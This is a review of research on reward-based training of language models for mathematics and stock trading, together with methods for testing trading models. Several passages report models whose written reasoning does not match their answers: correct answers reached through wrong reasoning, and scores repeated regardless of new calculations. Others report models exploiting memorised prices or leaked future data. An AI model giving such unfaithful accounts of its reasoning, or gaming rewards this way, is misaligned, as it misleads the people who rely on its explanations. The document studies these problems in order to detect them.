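Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) defend the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They criticize a common test called Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of $K$ attempts gives the right answer. Models without this training often catch up with trained ones on the test when $K$ is large, and some researchers concluded that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

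But a large $K$ also rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, as judged by a model with eight billion parameters, and they checked some of its verdicts by hand. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts pass both checks, their score is

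$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}$$

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, when an answer counted only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained model kept a clear lead at every number of attempts per problem ($K$) up to 1,024. The original model had seemed to catch up when only final answers were scored, largely because it reached right answers through wrong reasoning.

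They also trained copies of the untrained model on traces from different stages of the reinforcement learning. Copies trained on later traces did better, and those trained on the final traces came close to the accuracy of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. This is fairly strong evidence that the written reasoning had improved, since it doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

After 400 training steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question only about 70% of the correct answers came with correct reasoning. GRPO could not fix the incorrect reasoning in the rest, because it learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, and when all the answers are correct, they all get the same reward.

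These findings conflict with Yu and colleagues' less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues tested a model ten times as large, mostly on hard mathematics, where Yu and colleagues also saw the traces improve. Also, a judge can find every step correct without testing whether the model needed those steps to reach its answer.

### Why the mathematics may not carry over

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning under one main condition. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a sound trace earns the reward and $\beta$ the chance that an unsound one does. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes sound traces more likely. The version of the proof that Wen and colleagues published in 2025 also gives the size of the effect. For a large group in which a share $p_c$ of the traces is sound, the average advantage of a sound trace is

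$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The table applies this to the success rates used earlier for arithmetic and shares, and to an invented bull market in which every unsound trace ends in "buy". Half of the traces are sound in each case.

| Setting | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Average advantage of a sound trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 95% | 5% | +0.90 |
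| Shares | 55% | 50% | +0.05 |
| Shares in a bull market | 55% | 60% | −0.05 |

In the bull market, careful analysis sometimes leads the model to answer "sell", which loses reward, so the same theorem predicts that training will make sound reasoning rarer. Wen and colleagues accept that their condition can fail because of a model's biases and false beliefs, but a market can make it fail even for a model with neither.

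The proof also applies to each prompt separately, while the rates in the table are averages over many prompts. If a takeover rumour lifts the shares of a company with weak accounts, then $\alpha$ is below $\beta$ for that prompt, and training on it penalises the sound traces. Training favours sound reasoning overall only if the prompts that reward it outweigh the others.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that gives a sense of how much label noise training can tolerate. Researchers reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% using clean labels. With 50% reversed it learned nothing, and Llama 3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Separating analysis that is right 55% of the time from guessing is about as hard as learning from labels of which 47.5% are reversed. A Qwen model might manage this with enough independent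 examples, but 47.5% is close to the level at which Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing, and that model's MATH-500 result may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

A more basic difference is that a mathematics question already determines its answer, as Mao and colleagues point out, so a model can improve just by making better use of what it has read. A prompt about a company leaves its share price over the next two weeks almost entirely uncertain. If perfect analysis gives a 55% chance of a rise, 99% of the original uncertainty remains. Even if random rewards bring out a hidden ability to read accounts, the model still won't know about events that haven't happened.

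The evidence from finance so far fits the pessimistic view that models learn only the answer format. Training on returns alone halved Trade-R1's reasoning score in the Chinese market. However, a judge assigned that score, and nobody truncated the written reasoning to test whether the answers would change.

### A market-trained model that writes no reasoning

If market training works because of written reasoning, a model that writes no reasoning should do badly. Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026) trained such a model in *FinSMART*. It reads a news article about a company and outputs one word: positive, negative or neutral. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it using GRPO on about 30,000 articles published up to the end of 2018.

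The label is positive if the share price rose and beat the S&P 500 by more than 0.5 percentage points on the day of publication, negative if it fell and lagged by more than 0.5 points, and neutral otherwise. The rewards are uneven:

- +2.0 for the right direction;
- +0.1 for a correct "neutral";
- −1.5 for the opposite direction;
- −1.0 for missing a move or predicting one that did not happen.

Each day, a portfolio bought the 35% of companies with the best FinSMART scores and bet against the 35% with the worst. It returned 264.9% in total from January 2019 to June 2021. The same trading method returned 109.8% with scores from FinDPO, a model that the same team had trained on human labels. The Sharpe ratio was 1.97 for FinSMART and 1.12 for FinDPO. Iacovides and colleagues mention no trading costs, which could be large because the portfolio closes every position daily. At 0.05% per purchase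 or sale, costs would use up roughly half of the return.

The choice of label is also suspect because the articles may already contain it. The untrained model's reading of articles from one source had a correlation of 0.41 with that day's excess returns and only 0.03 with the next day's, so Iacovides and colleagues trained on same-day returns. They tested on next-day returns, so the test itself does not use the label. But many news articles explain a price move that has already happened. If an article mentions that the shares jumped 8% this morning, the model can find its label in the text, as a model could with labels based on past returns.

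FinSMART shows that market rewards can improve a model's simulated trading results even when the model writes no analysis. Higher returns after training are therefore poor evidence that a model's written reasoning is good. The experiment cannot show that written reasoning is useless, because Iacovides and colleagues did not train a version that writes its reasoning before answering.

*Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis, 2025) has been cited to justify leaving out the written reasoning. It found that quick answers matched experts' labels of financial sentiment better than deliberate reasoning did. Classifying the tone of a sentence is much easier than valuing a company, so this is weak evidence about investment theses. *The Price of Thought* (2026) cites a closer comparison, Sitjar's test of a model that trades an S&P 500 fund. Switching on the model's step-by-step reasoning did not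 improve its trading or calibration overall. Neither study trained its models on market rewards.

### Errors that show up on reading

Before running any experiment, a developer should read some of the model's analyses. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, provides a useful checklist of 22 types of reasoning error, grouped into four classes. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found these errors when they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index each month from April 2025 to January 2026.

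| Class | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 5 | Uses the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, for Amadeus IT Group; combines 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price |
| Interpreting finance | 6 | Treats a low price-earnings ratio as a bad sign; adds debt in dollars to a market value in euros |
| Calculating | 5 | Gives a weighted score as 0.71 when the inputs make it 0.56; replaces missing earnings with zero |
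| Managing its own reasoning | 6 | Admits that a figure is wrong and keeps using it; gives every bank the same score of 0.85 |

They give no error rates because, they argue, these depend too much on the prompt and the model, but they found that errors became less frequent over the ten months. The chatbots were general-purpose products, so the list does not show how market training affects a model. Trading-R1's Microsoft thesis, which divided the share price by nine months of earnings, contains the kind of error they list.

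Some of these errors are direct signs that the answer does not come from the reasoning. One chatbot repeated its earlier final score beneath a new set of calculations. The identical scores for banks and the corrected figure that changed nothing are signs of the same problem. A reader can spot such cases without special access to the model. But a consistent analysis can be just as disconnected from the answer, and a reader could not tell from the text. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's phrase "fluency trap" fits this problem.

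Their returns are harder to use as evidence. Average monthly excess return rose from 0.35% with a simple question to 2.24% with a detailed method to follow, and to 3.04% with a version labelled chain-of-thought reasoning. In that version, people corrected the chatbots' mistakes, so the improvement does not show that the chatbots' own reasoning helped. The share of stocks whose direction the chatbots predicted correctly fell from 57.9% to 57.1%.

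### A test plan for a trading model

No published study appears to have cut short the reasoning traces of a model trained on market rewards, or to have trained a matching model to answer without reasoning. In the closest experiment, Deng and colleagues reversed good and bad news, which affected their trained model slightly less than the untrained one. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested trading agents without market training and found that delaying their trades made results worse, so the trades did respond to current information. It also used another model to label whether each explanation refers to news, prices or existing holdings, but an explanation can refer to news that had no effect on the trade.

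The table lists the results to expect from a model that analyses its input and from one that has learned to imitate an analyst.

| Test | Analysis | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate the trace | The rating firms up as the trace covers the important evidence | The rating is there from the start, or stays open until the last sentence |
| Reverse the key news | The rating moves in the right direction and the trace explains why | The rating stays the same, even if the text mentions the new facts |
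| Hide the names | Most ratings stay the same | Many ratings change or fall back to a default such as "buy" |
| Shuffle the training labels | The model trained on real labels does better on new dates | Both models do about equally well |
| Train a direct-answer twin | The model that reasons does better | The twin does about equally well |

The tester should cut each trace at about ten points, including before the first word, and record the probability the model gives each rating at each cut. The same test should be run on the untrained model for comparison. It also helps to edit a trace, for example by changing "profits rose" to "profits fell", and let the model continue from there. If the model uses its trace, either its rating should change or the rest of the trace should mention that the edited text contradicts the input.

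One test is to reverse the news in the prompt and see whether the model's rating changes. The edited story has to be consistent. If a company now misses its profit forecast, the figures and any quoted reactions must change too, or the model may reasonably give the story less weight. Each prompt also needs a control edit that should not affect the rating, such as changing the auditor's name. The tester should score the rating separately from the wording, because the wording changes easily. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that even placebo feedback can make a trading agent sound more aware of risk.

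This test needs relatively few prompts because it doesn't use market outcomes, so luck in prices doesn't affect the results. If important edits change 30% of ratings and control edits change 10%, the sample-size formula used earlier for market labels gives about 60 prompts of each kind, compared with about 1,560 independent cases for telling 55% accuracy from 50%.

One test is to hide the company's identity and see whether the model's rating changes. This means removing company, product and executive names, dates, and any figure distinctive enough to identify the company. Some ratings may change for good reasons, since knowing an industry's history is part of analysis. A sharper test swaps in another company's name and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. If the rating depends on the name rather than the accounts, the model has probably memorised a list of winners, as Sun and colleagues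 suspected of their own model. Measuring whether the model still makes a profit with the names hidden is a separate test, and its result does depend on the market.

In a **shuffled-label test**, the developer trains a second model on the same prompts and the same mix of labels, but assigns the labels to the wrong dates. All versions of a prompt for the same stock and date must still share one label. Any improvement that both models show, such as tidier theses, more valid ratings or better arithmetic, did not come from real market outcomes. Gupta and Joshi recommend random-reward and format-reward baselines for the same reason. Results with random rewards vary widely between runs, so one shuffled run is not enough. If the model trained on the real labels does better, those labels taught it something, but that could be momentum or a list of stock names.

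The developer can train a second model that outputs only a rating, using the same starting model, data, market reward and number of updates as the model that writes out its reasoning. Comparing the two on the same stocks and dates removes much of the market's noise. Small differences in return will still be hard to interpret, so the developer should also compare the models on questions with calculable answers and on forecasts of events.

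The results are more informative together than separately. If the rating follows the reversed news but is settled before the trace begins, the model is responding to evidence and writing its explanation afterwards. Its decisions may be good, but a reader cannot rely on the thesis to explain them. If truncation changes the rating but reversing the news does not, the decision comes from something the model writes that has little to do with the company, possibly a random choice near the end of the trace. If the twin earns the same returns as a model that passes the other tests, the written analysis does not improve returns, and its value is that a person can use it to check the decision.

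## Testing whether the profits show skill

A trading model can lose money despite passing every test of its reasoning. In a backtest, which simulates trading on past data, even a model that writes nonsense can make a profit if its training data included what happened next, it held shares while the market rose, or it was lucky. To rule these out, a developer should test on dates after the model's training data, hide company names, and subtract trading costs. The developer should also compare the result with an index and a simple trading rule, repeat the run with several random seeds, and cover several market periods.

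Most of the recent evidence on these checks comes from prompted models, which received instructions and data but no training on market labels. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six such models on three periods of the US stock market: the rally of January to November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, the model read prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large companies and chose what to buy and sell. It could hold up to ten stocks and could not bet against any. Wang analysed 91 runs.

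### New dates and hidden names

Look-ahead bias can enter a backtest through the model's memory. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, versus 53% for always guessing the more common one. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves in 2022, but only 0.25 with moves after its training data ended. Test dates therefore need to come after both the base model's training data and any examples the developer added.

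The bias can also enter through the input. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 appears beside the 16:00 closing price. Using 2026 data, Wang tested a rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date and trades were made at the closing price. It lost 0.067% per trade when it could use a headline only after publication and had to trade at the next opening price.

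Wang's program searches for such leaks without calling the model again. It replays the model's recorded decisions in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. If any earlier prompt changes, future information has leaked into it. A leak that lasts one evening shows up only if the randomness begins right after a day on which the model made a decision. The program missed 12 of 16 leaks that Wang had planted in the 2026 runs when it used fixed days, but with decision days it caught all 48 leaks across the three periods and raised no false alarms.

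Testing for false alarms is as important as testing with planted leaks. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, Xue (2026) asked language models to find planted rule violations in records of trades and software actions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found both violations in 78 of 100 records that contained two, but it also reported problems in 98 of 100 clean records. A developer who counted only the violations it found would have overrated it as an auditor.

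Wang ran each period twice, once with real names and once with company names, dates and price levels disguised to limit the use of memory. Across 43 pairs of runs, real names raised the return by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and the models with names also held more of the market. In a separate test, names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts, even though its recall of 2022 was good.

This is less reassuring for a market-trained model, because training on past dates rewards any rollout that successfully uses remembered prices, a reward that a merely prompted model never receives. A developer should therefore compare named and disguised runs before and after training. If the gap widens, the model has probably learned to use what it remembers about particular companies.

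### Alpha, beta and a simple trend rule

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio's returns move with the market. Alpha is the average return that remains after subtracting what this exposure would have earned. The usual way to estimate both is to fit a line through the returns:

$$r_t-r_{f,t}=\alpha+\beta\,(m_t-r_{f,t})+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the portfolio's return on day $t$, $m_t$ is the index's return, $r_{f,t}$ is the risk-free rate, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of that day's return that the line does not explain. Suppose cash pays 4% in a year when the index returns 12%. A portfolio split equally between cash and the index returns 8%. Its beta is 0.5 and its alpha is zero, because anyone could have earned the same return without analysing a company.

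Excess return, which Trade-R1 uses as its reward, is a cruder measure than alpha because it treats every portfolio as having a beta of 1. The table shows how much the two measures can differ, using GPT-5.6 Luna's average over six disguised runs in each period. The alphas also adjust for tilts towards small companies, growth companies and recent winners.

| Period | Model's return | Index fund | Excess return | Beta | Alpha per year |
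|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +7.8% | +12.1% | −4.3 points | 0.35 | +3.5% |
| 2022 | −3.7% | −18.6% | +14.9 points | 0.29 | −3.0% |
| 2020 | +0.9% | +17.2% | −16.3 points | 0.30 | −8.4% |

The model earned its excess return in 2022 by having less money in shares while they fell, which is not evidence of skill. A reward based on excess return would reinforce keeping less money in shares in a falling market and penalize it in a rising one. A better reward would subtract beta times the index's return from the model's return, although the developer would have to estimate beta using only data from before the decision date.

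None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is only weak evidence against skill, because one run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year and would have to reach roughly 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The models' stock picks therefore probably added nothing and may have cost money.

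Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to random stocks from the same sector on the same day. A run with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and the models' runs ranked at the 54th. The stocks the models sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days.

A simple trend-following rule based on moving averages, with no forecasts, beat every agent in both 2026 and 2020, returning 19.0% and 67.4%. In 2022 it lost 5.9%, which was worse than the average result of five of the six models. Wang tested five such rules, and the other four did much worse in 2026, so choosing the best one afterwards makes simple rules look better than they are. The list of stocks also raised returns in 2020, because it contains companies that are large today. Holding all 56 in equal amounts returned 40.1% that year. A developer should choose the rule before seeing the results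 and give it the same stocks, dates and costs as the model.

### Subtracting the costs of trading

A signal can predict returns but be too weak to cover the cost of trading on it. When GPT-5.6 Luna scored the tone of headlines, its scores had a small but statistically significant correlation with the next day's returns. But the top-ranked stocks changed so often that a cost of 0.027% per purchase or sale would have eliminated the gain.

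Running a model once under ideal trading conditions and once under realistic ones does not isolate the effect of trading costs, because the difference in returns also reflects random variation in the model's answers. Xue ran five models both ways in simulated markets that rose over 24 days. The realistic version delayed trades, limited their size and raised their cost. The models made the same sequence of decisions in only 19.8% of 450 pairs of runs, and all of those matches came from a model that almost never traded. Of the pairs that differed, 61% already differed at the first response, before trading conditions could have had any effect.

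Replaying the same stored answers under both sets of conditions removes this variation. In the replay, realistic conditions lowered the return by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the 16.4% return under ideal conditions, and lowered the Sharpe ratio by about a fifth. These figures apply only to one set of artificial markets. The replay also leaves out any change in behaviour, such as trading less after a costly delay, so a developer still needs complete runs with costs to estimate what an investor would earn.

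### How much of a return is luck?

The standard error of a Sharpe ratio depends mainly on the length of the test. With $N$ independent daily returns, the daily ratio has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt N$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{252}$, because a year has about 252 trading days, gives the error of the annual ratio:

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{252}{N}}$$

A three-month test has about 63 trading days, so the standard error is $\sqrt{4}$, or 2. It falls to 1 after one year and 0.5 after four. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good, therefore needs about four years of daily returns before its measured ratio is likely to be twice its standard error. Wang's results fit this formula. After roughly a year, the 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, and the formula gives 2 × 1.96 × 1, or 3.92.

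The model also adds randomness. Two runs of the same model over the same dates, with different seeds, ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. If the returns follow a normal distribution, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs. It would then take about 40 runs of each model to measure the difference between two models with a standard error of one point.

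Repeating a backtest over the same dates doesn't reduce the effect of market luck on the results. A model trained on market outcomes also varies from one training run to the next, so a developer should repeat the training as well as the backtest.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) adds two useful checks from live cryptocurrency trading agents. The first is to give two groups of agents identical instructions and compare their results. The groups in the paper ended about $3,500 apart, so a smaller difference between two versions of an agent could easily be noise. The second is to shift the trading schedule slightly. In one case, a 15-minute shift between otherwise identical agents changed a loss of $88 into a gain of $21.

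The researchers also began calculating uncertainty from the number of market days instead of the number of trades. Treating every trade as independent had made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, as if they had counted each observation about six times.

A test over many days can still mislead if the days all come from one kind of market. In Wang's test on 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 25.4% and the index fund 17.2%, but in 2026 the model returned 8.1% and the fund 12.1%. A rising market would also have hidden the agents' poor timing in the 2020 crash. They had 69% of their money in shares at the February peak, 14% at the March bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

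### Trading-R1's backtest

Trading-R1's test meets few of these standards. It covers June to August 2024, and the results include five large technology-related companies and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

| Check | What the backtest provides |
|---|---|
| Dates after the training data | The test falls inside the January 2024 to May 2025 data span |
| Hidden names | No comparison |
| Index and trend rule | Comparisons with other language models only |
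| Trading costs | None mentioned |
| Several seeds | One result per model and asset |
| Several market periods | One period of three months |

Xiao and colleagues say they excluded the test period from training, but their figure of roughly 100,000 training examples matches the whole data span, including the test dates. Without the 63 test days, the total would be about 81,500 (291 days × 14 tickers × 20 versions). The most charitable explanation is that they counted the full dataset before setting the test period aside.

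Even then, training on later dates would leak information about the summer of 2024. A prompt from early September 2024 can contain the previous 15 days of prices, 30 days of news and 90 days of changes in analysts' ratings. Training would therefore expose the model to information about much of the test period and about which companies did well afterwards. If the labels use forward returns, the labels for late May depend on June prices. The base model, Qwen3-4B, dates from 2025, so its pretraining data may also cover these months.

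News timing may also leak future information. Xiao and colleagues filter news by date but do not specify whether simulated trades happen at the close or at the next opening price. If the prompt includes evening headlines and the trade happens at that day's close, the model gets the same unfair advantage as the headline rule described earlier.

Trading-R1 reports a 3.34% return on SPY over three months but no index comparison. The S&P 500 rose 7% in that time, from about 5,278 at the close on 31 May 2024 to 5,648 on 30 August, so an investor who just held SPY would have earned about twice as much. Trading-R1 may have taken less risk, but we can't tell how much less without its daily positions or its beta.

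The effect of costs is harder to estimate because the number of trades is also missing. For example, a strategy that switched once a week between betting on a rise and betting on a fall would make two trades per switch. At 0.05% per trade, it would lose about 1.3 percentage points to costs over 13 weeks, roughly a quarter of Trading-R1's average return of 5.0%.

Xiao and colleagues give the Sharpe ratio for NVIDIA as 1.88 in the text but 2.72 in the table. The table also gives 2.72 for the version trained only on examples, although that version had a lower return and its largest fall from a peak was about half as big. A copying error seems likely, but it hardly matters which figure is right, because the 95% interval includes zero either way. With a standard error of 2, it runs from about −2.0 to 5.8 for the lower figure and from −1.2 to 6.6 for the higher one.

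The comparison with GPT-4.1 on Apple shares, with ratios of 1.80 against 1.24, is no more conclusive. Even if the two models' daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their ratios would have a standard error of about 0.9, which is larger than the difference itself. The selection of assets is also unclear. Xiao and colleagues list Google among the companies they tested but report no results for it, and it was not one of the 14 training tickers.

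The best evidence that Trading-R1 has skill is that it earned more than the untrained Qwen-4B on all six assets over the same days. But its training labels favoured buying, and a model that became more willing to buy would also have earned more while the market rose 7%, so the backtest can't show whether Trading-R1 has skill. Estimating beta before and after training would help separate the effect of greater willingness to buy from that of better analysis.

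### Does more reasoning improve the trades?

If the written reasoning is useful, letting a model reason for longer might improve its trades. *The Price of Thought*, published in September 2026, tested this by prompting DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On 241 dates in 2024, each model ranked 100 US stocks using numerical data, news with company names, or news with the names removed. A fixed rule bought the top ten, bet against the bottom ten and held each position for five days. The two sides were equal in size, so market-wide moves largely cancelled out. Each purchase or sale cost 0.10%.

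The main comparison was between each model's lowest reasoning setting and its "low" setting. Three models and three kinds of input gave nine tests, none of which showed a reliable change in returns. The largest estimated gain was about 0.06% a day, from DeepSeek with numerical data, with a 95% interval from −0.07% to 0.20%. That gain would be worth about 15% a year, so the tests could not rule out a valuable improvement. Most portfolios lost money after costs, with or without the extra reasoning.

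The researchers repeated some of the tests, running each model three times on 48 of the dates. With names removed from the news, extra reasoning lowered DeepSeek's return in all three runs, by an average of 0.09% a day, and the 95% interval excluded zero. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the effect of extra reasoning ranged from a gain of 0.058% a day to a loss of 0.067% on the same dates and inputs, so a developer who ran the test only once could have reported either a benefit or a harm.

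DeepSeek's results with numerical data also varied by period, from an estimated loss of 0.10% a day in the first half of 2024 to an estimated gain of 0.21% a day in the second. The difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but it shows how easily a six-month test could have led to the wrong conclusion.

The experiment shows that a longer reasoning trace is poor evidence of a better trade. But these models were not trained on market outcomes, so it does not show whether such training would make longer reasoning more useful. Testing that would require the same comparison on a market-trained model, with its data, portfolio rule and costs held fixed while the amount of reasoning changes.

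### Agents do respond to current information

A delay test in *LiveTradeBench* provides evidence that the agents do not trade at random, despite their lack of profit. *LiveTradeBench* ran 21 prompted models for 50 trading days from August to October 2025, using live prices and news. It then recalculated the returns as if each day's holdings had been those chosen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days earlier. Random decisions should do about equally well after a delay, but on average, longer delays led to worse results, with a loss of about 2% on Polymarket.

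The evidence is weaker for stocks. A two-day delay improved returns by 0.03%. The published formula also drops days from both ends of the test as the delay grows, so a 16-day delay leaves 18 of the 50 days. The agents earned an average of 3.6% on stocks over the full test, and covering only 18 days would reduce that to about 1.3% even if the delay did no harm. On Polymarket, the agents lost an average of 22%, so a shorter test should have reduced their losses. The finding that delays made results worse is therefore more convincing there.

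But responding to information doesn't guarantee a profit, and 17 of the 21 agents lost money on Polymarket. Similarly, in Wang's results, the five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with positive news, but the news score had almost no correlation with returns over the next five days. In tests with two of the models, removing all headlines changed the return by −0.3 percentage points, and giving each stock another company's headlines changed it by −2.2 points. The intervals for both changes included zero. By the time the agents could trade on the news, most of the price move was over.

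Live agents have done no better. Barton and colleagues studied two fleets of agents that their company ran in 2026, one trading cryptocurrency tokens with users' own money and the other trading mostly with simulated money at live prices. Neither fleet showed an ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. From June to late July, the second fleet lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 with no fees, so fees explain only about a third of the loss.

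Over four days in August, 41% of that fleet's completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Under Barton and colleagues' own rule about counting market days, this comparison has only four observations, so the gap is much less certain than the number of trades suggests. The human sample came from a leaderboard and may leave out people who had lost everything.

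The agents' response to current prices may partly be a response to the layout of the prompt, which listed the three assets that had risen the most. They chose the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed, although the two were in similar market conditions. Changing the order or length of such lists would show how much of a model's apparent judgement depends on them.

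### What carries over to market-trained models

These experiments don't show that market training fails. A trained model might find a signal that a prompted one misses, especially if its developer supplies data that other investors lack. But luck affects both kinds of model, and training adds opportunities to memorise winners or learn a permanent preference for buying, so a market-trained model needs stricter checks than a prompted one.

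A natural test is to compare the trained model's profits with those of the same model before market training, using the same days and trading rule. This cancels out some of the effect of market movements, but often not enough. In *The Price of Thought*, paired tests covered almost a year, and the smallest differences they could reliably detect were about 0.06% to 0.19% a day, or 16% to 48% a year. Few developers could expect better analysis alone to produce an improvement that large.

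Individual decisions can provide a more sensitive test of skill than total returns. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales from the 91 runs by how each stock performed against the index over the next five days. The average advantage was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09% that allows for decisions made on the same day. A developer could score a market-trained model and its untrained version the same way, using dates after both models' training data ends. If training taught useful analysis, the trained model should choose better stocks than the untrained version or random selection from the same sectors would, even in months when both models' portfolios lose money.
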